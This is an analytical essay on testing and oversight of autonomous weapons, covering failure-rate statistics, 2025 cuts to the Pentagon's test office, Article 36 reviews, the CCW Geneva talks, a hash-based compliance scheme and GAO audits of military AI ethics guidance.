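Say that a weapon has a fixed probability *p* of attacking the wrong thing each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through one trial cleanly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials cleanly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

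(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong attacks in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
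| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Sixty trials without a failure cannot rule out that a weapon attacks the wrong thing nearly one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but sixty trials are too few to show it. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, which would last more than four years at twenty a day. One failure in sixty trials raises the bound to about 7.7%, and allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 in 10,000 bound to about 47,000.

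A weapon's error rate also depends on what counts as a trial. A munition that circles for an hour may examine 200 objects before it attacks. If it wrongly selects one object in 10,000 as a target, about 2% of its flights will include such an error. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.01% per object, though a commander would see the higher rate per flight.

Testers can manage with fewer tests by using what they know about the design and by concentrating on hard cases, such as an ambulance beside a tank, where failures should appear sooner. Testing hard cases is a good way to find faults, but a weapon's failure rate on them is not its failure rate in ordinary use. An auditor who reads a test report therefore needs to know how the testers picked the cases as well as how many the weapon passed.

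### What combat does to the numbers

The formula assumes that trials are independent, and that they resemble the situations in which soldiers will use the weapon. Combat undermines both assumptions. If fifty drones with the same software fly over the same village, and the software mistakes a particular kind of tractor for a rocket launcher, all fifty may make that mistake, so their flights count as something closer to one trial than fifty. The same problem affects testing, where a few hundred runs over one desert range in one season give little evidence of how the weapon will perform in a wet European town.

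Another, simpler assumption is that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. On a range, testers place the targets and know what each one is. In a war, the weapon may destroy the only good evidence of what it hit, and the crew may mistakenly record a success.

A computer can simulate millions of attacks overnight, include civilians without endangering any, and repeat the whole set for every software update. Simulation can also help testers choose which situations to use their few live trials on. But 30,000 simulated runs without a failure only put a bound on the weapon's failure rate in the simulator. Whether that bound holds for the real weapon depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces things like dust on a lens or a half-hidden vehicle, and engineers have to check that against live trials. The law that requires operational testing of major programmes does not accept an assessment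 based only on simulation, which seems right for weapons like these.

Most of the evidence about the rarest failures has to come after fielding. A force that used a weapon 1,000 times a month would reach 30,000 uses in two and a half years. Those uses are informative only if units record all of them, including the uneventful ones, because ten wrong attacks in 500 uses is a much higher failure rate than ten in 50,000. An incident repository like the one in the Senate committee's bill would supply the number of wrong attacks, but someone would still have to supply the total number of uses. Investigators would also need the software version for each use, since otherwise they would be calculating a single failure rate for versions that may behave differently.

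The drawback is that people near the weapon's targets bear the risk while the military gathers its evidence. A cautious military would start in places with few civilians, keep a supervisor who can call off an attack, and loosen these limits as it gathers more evidence. Monitoring also needs staff who know the weapon well enough to notice a pattern, and by 2026 the test office was short of them.

### The cuts of 2025

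Defence Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025 ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 (82 civilians and 12 military personnel) to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

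Much of that money had gone to contractors. Between 100 and 200 contract staff were to leave within a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Many of the contracts were with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that supplied technical analysis and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. Its head, Norton Schwartz, told employees that the institute could not keep its existing staff without the money, CBS News reported.

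GAO's audit a year later found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining action officers had more programmes to follow, some in unfamiliar fields. They told the auditors that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to the institute's test data for about two months and had less secure office space for work on classified programmes. Gaps in expertise appeared in electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Electronic warfare includes jamming and spoofing, two of the most likely ways for an enemy to make an autonomous weapon fail.

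The office later regained some of the posts. GAO's staffing table adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. (Published totals for the period before the cut differ, partly because some count authorised posts and others count people.) The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, but the team for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The office also lost its senior civilian deputy directors, who had provided continuity when directors changed and could deal with the services' leaders on more equal terms.

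The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though not all of the drop was due to the cuts. Employees told GAO that some programmes had ended or merged, but that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. The evidence that the cuts harmed testing comes largely from the people left with the extra work, who have an interest in saying so, but their account is believable because it fits the staffing figures and the two-month loss of data.

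By 31 July 2026, all the office's unclassified annual reports had also been removed from its website. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them and pointed out that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted annual report. These reports had already been public, so secrecy is a weak reason for removing them. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

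### What Congress did about the money

Members of Congress objected to the cuts early on, but mostly in ways that did not bind the Pentagon. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain them, given the growing need for independent testing, especially against cyber and electronic attack (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). The defence act for fiscal 2026 directed the secretary to request enough money for the director to meet the office's legal duties. In January 2026 negotiators from both chambers praised the office's value in preventing "catastrophic failure", in a statement that Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) describes as a formal but non-binding warning. They also provided $336 million, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according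 to a Bloomberg story carried by ArcaMax.

Three months later the administration asked for $112.4 million for the operational test office for fiscal 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). The request for all military research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion. The office's budget would be 33 cents for every $1,000 in that total, down from about $2.40 in fiscal 2025. The Senate committee wanted to make this office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work against an adapting enemy.

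As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not settled the office's budget for the year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027. It also includes full-year spending bills, but not the main defence one. Temporary funding usually continues at roughly the previous year's rate, so the extension would delay the cut without rejecting it.

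In the separate compromise defence bill, the titles of the sections on testing closely match the problems of lost senior posts, missing reports and dependence on a contractor's database. But a bill of this kind sets policy and does not provide the money. GAO had also suggested that Congress consider whether the director needs more authority over staffing, and whether the law should explicitly require oversight of programmes on the fast route. Without that requirement, even a better-staffed office could leave most of the new drones without oversight.

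### Does independent testing delay weapons?

Hegseth defends the cuts partly on grounds of speed, and American weapons do take a long time to develop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years. In 2019 it was about ten years, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article.

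Testing does play some part in delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), an audit of test policy, notes that programmes have blamed delays on problems discovered during testing. But if a trial reveals that a missile cannot find its target, the delay comes from repairing the missile, and skipping the trial would mean delivering it sooner with the fault unrepaired.

The annual assessment points mainly to earlier decisions. Programmes set schedules that were too optimistic, and 18 of the 40 that joined the fast route between 2018 and 2025 did so before their technology was ready. Seven of eight programmes then on the route still had immature technologies. The test office oversees only a small share of fast-route programmes, so it is unlikely to explain the route's troubles as a whole. These figures do not measure how many weeks the director's approval adds to a typical programme,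 and some of those weeks may well be wasted, but they are unlikely to account for much of a 12-year average.

The December audit suggests a better way to save time. GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, seek users' views throughout, and use "digital twins", virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the fast route, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. On the Air Force's T-7A training jet, officials had trouble getting test data promptly, according to the Military.com article.

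The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would require testers to agree with users on a process for getting their continuing feedback. It planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning groups. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, with most target dates falling between the end of 2026 and January 2028. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had still not addressed any of them.

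Early and repeated testing suits autonomous weapons especially well, because a tester who joins at the design stage can ask for a recorder before it becomes expensive to add, and can then examine each update as it arrives. But this approach takes more of a tester's time than a single large trial at the end. With five civilian posts for land and expeditionary warfare, the office would struggle to do this for more than a few weapons.

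## National legal reviews and the United Nations talks

The United States chose to create the Pentagon's approval review and test office. Most countries have accepted a separate duty under international law, the legal weapons review, in which a state examines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own rules.

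### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". Because the duty covers acquisition, a state that buys a weapon must review it even if the seller already has.

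A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could aim it at a military target or limit its effects. Few weapons fail completely, so the most useful result of a review is often a set of conditions on the weapon's use. For example, a reviewer might accept a radar-hunting munition over the open sea but not over a city whose airport has a similar radar.

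The protocol lets each state set its own review procedure. Military lawyers usually conduct the reviews, but no outside body appoints them, checks their reasoning or receives a copy of their findings, and the state does not have to publish anything. Of the protocol's more than 170 parties, researchers know of only about twenty with a standing procedure. The real number is uncertain because states do not have to disclose that they have one.

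The makers of the Altius, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are based in the United States, Israel and Turkey, none of which has joined the protocol. The United States still has a policy of legal review for its weapons. Wood and Hamilton (2026) date that policy to 1974 in *Winning by the Rules* and distinguish it from the senior approval review for autonomous weapons.

### What autonomy changes

The software in an autonomous weapon helps decide who is a combatant, so a lawyer reviewing the weapon needs test results that show how well it does this. A rifle can be reviewed without such results because the soldier makes that decision. Massingham and McKenzie, in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, expect the review of a conventional weapon to cover matters such as its range, effects and failure rate. For an autonomous weapon, they would add the data engineers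 used to program or teach it, its predictability, and any evidence that it learns by itself.

Article 36 sets no error rate, so reviewers also have to decide which results are good enough. If a reviewer allowed a munition to attack the wrong target at most once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that it met that limit. A reviewer in another country might allow one error in 100 uses, which would require only about 300 such trials. Both governments could truthfully say that the weapon had passed legal review.

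The conditions on use also matter more. Mexico told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that reviews are necessary to identify in advance the conditions under which these weapons can be used lawfully, according to a United Nations transcript. For software that has learned from examples, those conditions should stay close to the ones the testers tried.

A software update can make an earlier review obsolete. Most proposals call for a new review only after a significant change, which works well enough for hardware changes such as a larger warhead. But as Wood and Hamilton point out, even a small change to training data can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so engineers may have to test the new version to find out whether it needs a new review. A practical rule would be to run a fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the legal review if the results changed by more than an agreed amount,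 although the tests would miss some new faults.

### Test records and criminal intent

Test records could also become evidence in a war crimes trial. Massingham and McKenzie explain that the International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused intended the prohibited result or knew it was "virtually certain" to happen. Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. A commander whose autonomous weapon kills civilians can say they neither intended nor expected those deaths.

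A documented test can support or contradict that defence. If a commander reads a report showing that a munition attacks any large vehicle, including buses, and then sends the munition over a bus station, the commander can hardly claim ignorance. A report showing that the munition reliably ignored buses would help the commander.

Massingham and McKenzie accept that not everyone who uses a weapon will see its full legal review, so they want armed forces to document how they distribute its contents and to make that record available to investigators. Without the record, investigators cannot tell a commander who never heard about a fault from one who knew and used the weapon anyway. An officer who has not read the test report is also harder to convict, which gives officers a reason not to read it. Armed forces could remove that incentive by requiring officers to sign for a list of known failures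 before they use the weapon.

Even with good records, courts would probably convict few people. If tests show that a munition attacks a civilian vehicle on one flight in twenty, a commander who knows this and launches one takes a 5% risk, which is far from virtual certainty. If the commander launches 100 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A court might still ask what the commander knew about the particular flight that killed someone. Some national courts punish recklessness, and separate rules govern commanders' responsibility for their subordinates and states' responsibility for their forces.

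### A proposal for faster reviews

Wood and Hamilton note that the testing for each review can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version of its software. If the review starts only when the weapon is ready for use, officials are already behind the software's development, and engineers must redo everything they have since built on top of any defect the officials find.

One proposal is for the United States and other NATO militaries to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. The legal review, the Pentagon's senior review and ordinary testing all draw on the same evidence, so better preparation would help all three. Its proponents are wary of simply cutting rules, many of which exist because of past accidents.

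Early advice has clear benefits, such as alerting a firm that its planned training data does not match the intended use. But firms would decide whether to consult the advisers, and could withhold an embarrassing problem from them. An adviser who had spent two years helping a company satisfy the law might also be reluctant to conclude that it had failed. Wood and Hamilton present the scheme as adding no oversight, so someone who has not advised the firm should still do the final review.

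### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto, and that they adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

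In 2023 states asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed these elements through successive drafts known as the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

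The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do without a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that day that the system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore presumably count even if its crew approved every strike, so nobody would have to prove which mode was on. Like the Pentagon directive, the report also distinguishes between a specific group of targets and a class of targets.

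The wording could also give legal reviewers more to examine. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted report covers weapons and components "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, contrasts a weather station, which a missile battery does not need in order to fire, with a network in which different sensors and software may identify a target each time. Under the new wording, states might have to review parts of such a network that are not weapons in themselves, though it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this. If they did, reviews would cover some of the targeting software that rules about weapons usually do not cover.

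### What the drafts contain on oversight

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) set out its provisional agreement in detail in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. A July 2026 draft went further in places. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, discussed it in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

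| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Changes during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | States should test weapons, "including realistic simulations" of their use | The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable environments |
| Legal review | States should review weapons, and modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects | By September reviews were a "must", which Turkey understood to add nothing to a state's existing obligations |
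| Traceability | No provision | The July draft required traceability, along with predictability, reliability and explainability |
| Records of attacks | No provision | The traceability requirement might imply some records |
| Incidents | States must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on possible violations of the law | The chair shortened what appears to be this paragraph, to avoid interfering in internal matters |
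| Accountability | States must ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command | The adopted report kept measures on responsibility and accountability |

These drafts are an imperfect guide to the adopted wording, because states were still rewriting the report in its last week. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not accept terms in the text on traceability as agreed legal language, and he added clarifications to meet their concerns, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. Austria later complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. Human Rights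 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The incident provision is the weakest part of the December draft for anyone outside the armed forces. It covers only incidents that may have broken the law, which leaves out most near misses. The reports stay inside the state, so an ally with the same drone might never hear of a fault. The accountability provision is similarly limited because it names no forum that could judge whether a state had held the right people responsible. Turkey also stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

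The ICRC supported the July draft but wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show how other objects can change status, it gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. Restricting targets in this way would also make testing easier, because software can be trained to recognize a tank but cannot determine from a bus's exterior who is using it that day.

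### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. A group of seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and wanted voluntary guidelines rather than a protocol.

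After talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots was disappointed and called it the lowest common denominator. The new mandate goes beyond the old one because the group now has to draft an instrument, but a state that objects to a binding text can still block it in 2028.

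The United States argued at the conference for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Reuters (2026) had reported in March that both countries made this argument. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

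The argument that existing law is sufficient is stronger for attacks than for oversight. Deliberately attacking civilians is already illegal, whatever the weapon. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets no testing standard and does not require states to log each attack or report near misses. States that have not joined the protocol are not even bound by its duty to review weapons.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one by the middle of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Earlier, on 29 October, 163 states had voted in a United Nations General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The 98 are a better guide to support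 for a treaty because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding.

### Could outsiders verify compliance?

Even a binding treaty might be hard to verify, since two physically identical drones can run different software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered how to verify a ban on weapons that decide on their own to fire. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option. They proposed checking after an attack whether a human had ordered it.

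Their scheme uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the code alone. It would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, their commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both people would have physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
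2. When the operator orders an attack, a sealed device on the console stores the time and a hash of the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. The state keeps the record itself.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which stores it and separately notes the time of firing.
4. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, and check that the boxes work.
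5. If evidence suggests that a weapon attacked by itself, the organisation asks the state for the record and calculates its hash again.

If the new hash matches the stored one, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The order's timestamp must also be earlier than the firing, and the weapon's box should contain the hash from that console. An attack with no matching order would need explaining.

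The obvious objection is that this could expose military secrets, and the safeguards only partly answer it. The organisation would normally hold only codes, which Gubrud and Altmann call "strings of gibberish", and a state could reveal selected details during an inquiry. But the times alone would show when and how often a force fired, which might be useful to an enemy. A single hash also covers a whole record, so a state could not prove one detail without showing someone the rest. Engineers could solve the second problem by dividing the record and hashing each piece separately.

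A state could also keep autonomous software secret and load it when war began. Gubrud and Altmann answer that effective autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which would be difficult to hide on a large scale. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2013, because developers can do more of the work in simulation and on cheap drones. The glass boxes would help if the state used registered weapons, because an autonomous attack would leave no record of a valid order, but they would not catch an unregistered drone without one.

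The scheme could also record a human who merely pressed a button whenever the machine proposed a target. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. The commander would need enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's recognition software. Many semi-autonomous weapons would fail this standard. The recording could show that an operator approved a target after two seconds with a blurred picture, but not what they were thinking during a longer look.

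Gubrud and Altmann designed these measures for a ban with a narrow exception for defensive weapons. If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons more widely, there would often be no human order for each target. The same technique could instead seal the activation order, the commander's limits, the software version and the sensor data behind each attack. Investigators would still lose some of these records to jamming.

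Some weapons treaties work with much less verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states have regularly respected the ban on blinding lasers although it has no compliance measures, and that non-governmental organisations monitor the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. But a landmine or a blinding laser is easier to recognise than an autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann's own scheme depends on someone having enough evidence to request a record. In the Libyan case, a United Nations report could have prompted such a request, but villagers who did not know what kind of drone had hit them would need an outside body willing to ask on their behalf.

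## The 2026 congressional audit of AI in the Pentagon

The United States already has an outside auditor that can examine military AI, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO works for Congress, so the defence secretary can't dismiss its staff or stop them publishing. On 14 October 2026, it published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI, including in software that recognises targets.

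A Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal 2025 asked for the review, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO was to examine how the department was implementing the guidance and who was overseeing that work. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on an AI news site. This audit is separate from GAO's audits of weapons testing.

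### The standard for the audit

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. An advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months developing them, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. In a May 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles and applied them to all its AI, including autonomous systems.

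The principles that matter most to an overseer are "traceable", "reliable" and "governable". Traceable AI has auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Reliable AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life. Governable AI can be switched off when it behaves in unintended ways.

The 2021 memorandum also set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

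- **Governance:** oversight and accountability within each part of the department and across the whole of it
- **Warfighter trust:** training for users, and testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and users' feedback
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and policies for managing risk from design onwards
- **Requirements validation:** responsible AI as part of the formal requirements for a system
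- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with universities, industry and allies
- **Workforce:** recruiting, training and keeping people who understand responsible AI

In 2022 the department followed this with a plan of 64 tasks. But the tenets are not binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told the American broadcaster NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The principles have more force for autonomous weapons that use AI, because Directive 3000.09 requires a plan for meeting them. Even so, neither the principles nor the tenets set an error rate or a schedule for checking systems, so an office could do very little and still claim to be following them.

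### Ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Officials in each answered questions about one AI project. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects, and officials thought the real number was probably higher.

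| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Formal requirements | Four officials said none were aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven officials expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had established them in guidance or begun to |
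| Oversight activities | Seven components had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

The guidance asks the offices, among other things, to look for risks, so the six that identified some did not necessarily do worse than the others. The four that found none may be more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked properly.

The answers about requirements are easier to interpret. Suppliers use requirements to decide what to build, and testers use them to decide what to measure. If the requirements for a target-recognition system don't mention monitoring, the supplier can fulfil the contract without providing it.

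Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out to NPR. That excuses gaps such as missing test results, but is a weaker excuse for not knowing whether anyone will monitor the system, since engineers have to plan for monitoring early.

GAO warned that the ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. Even a random sample of ten would have given only a very rough estimate. If three of the ten officials answered "don't know", the 95% confidence interval for the share giving that answer across all projects would run from about 7% to 65%.

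The answers also came from officials responsible for the projects, who had a reason to make the projects look good. Their admissions, such as that no requirements match the tenets, are therefore more believable than their assurances, such as promises of future monitoring. GAO did not test any weapon, so a project with good answers could still have software that mistakes buses for tanks.

### An office with three people

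GAO's strongest findings are about the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, and they don't depend on the ten projects. The office's Responsible AI Division had authority for ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported this shortage. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the remaining posts during a reorganisation. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

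The Responsible AI Working Council, which is supposed to coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The council has met since, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

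GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed by email to both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not carried out either by 22 October.

GAO can't force the Pentagon to act. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent a plan with a target date of September 2026, but by September 2025 it had provided no further information. In the October audit, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Congress can put such an order into law, so GAO's influence depends heavily on whether legislators take up its findings.

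### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to move faster, on the theory that troops would adopt AI more quickly if they trusted it. Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 lists some of the same safeguards, "test and evaluation and certification", among the "blockers" that the department wants to eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding (Department of War, 2026).

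Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race, driven by rapid progress in commercial AI, in which the United States could lose its lead. He does not want troops to work with models that are months or years old, so the department wants to deploy the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. He also expects that putting AI in operators' hands will produce feedback within days and let engineers update it faster than an enemy can adapt.

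The case for fast updates partly applies to safety too, since a crew that finds its drone attacking ambulances needs a fix quickly. But the strategy's metrics mostly cover speed, use and effect on the mission. It orders monthly reports on how quickly its leading projects deploy AI, and sets no comparable measure for errors or civilian harm. Without one, the department could meet its speed targets and never learn that its updates were making a weapon less reliable.

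The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, presumably including the tenets. The board cannot waive the law on operational testing of major programmes. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, and the strategy leaves unclear whether the board could bypass it. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the team that removes barriers can also take obstacles to the deputy secretary, who can waive the weapons review.

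The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, has been under the same official since August 2025. One under secretary is now responsible for developing new technology, removing barriers to it, and supervising the office that promotes responsible AI.

GAO finished the survey almost five months before Hegseth signed the strategy, so the answers don't reflect its effects. GAO could learn more about those effects by asking the same ten offices the same questions again.

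### Two other reviews

The DoD Inspector General had already examined the Pentagon's AI office in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which was meant to cover both the office's policy and how it bought and developed AI. The evaluators found that basic policy documents were overdue, including the office's charter, which was due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities.

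The inspector general therefore limited the evaluation to strategy and policy, and said it would consider a separate one on buying and developing AI. This was reasonable, since it's hard to audit an office whose duties are unclear. But it also meant that, because the department hadn't written its rules on time, the evaluation didn't examine its purchases. The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it supplied one of the missing documents.

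In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and reviewed 44 contracts and other agreements. It found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. All four agencies agreed to change this.

Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI projects, but the Pentagon does not have to, so GAO picked the four Pentagon cases with the help of officials and a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Like the October survey, this was not a representative sample. But a contract is better evidence than an official's description of it, and it shows, for instance, whether the government has a right to the supplier's test data. If officials on one drone programme learn too late that the government has no such right, and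 nobody records the lesson, officials on the next programme may sign a contract with the same omission.

### A proposal for independent audits

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, proposes a more demanding kind of audit for highly automated systems. Its 20 authors include engineers, lawyers, insurance specialists and a former chairman of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. They had civilian systems in mind, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, and based their scheme on financial auditing.

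An audit under this scheme has three parts. Before a system is used, its developers and operators assess what could go wrong, who could be harmed and how to reduce the risk. During use, the system keeps records that let investigators reconstruct failures and near misses. Auditors also check whether the system follows the rules of the place and industry where it operates.

The scheme would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that an organisation either meets or doesn't. For example, the Pentagon's tenet on monitoring might become a rule that every munition transmits its target classification and software version before impact, and that a named officer reviews any mismatch with the crew's report within seven days. An auditor could check whether both happened. But specific rules can still be bad, and a programme might follow them all while missing a danger they don't cover. The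 prior risk assessment helps with this only if people update it as they learn more.

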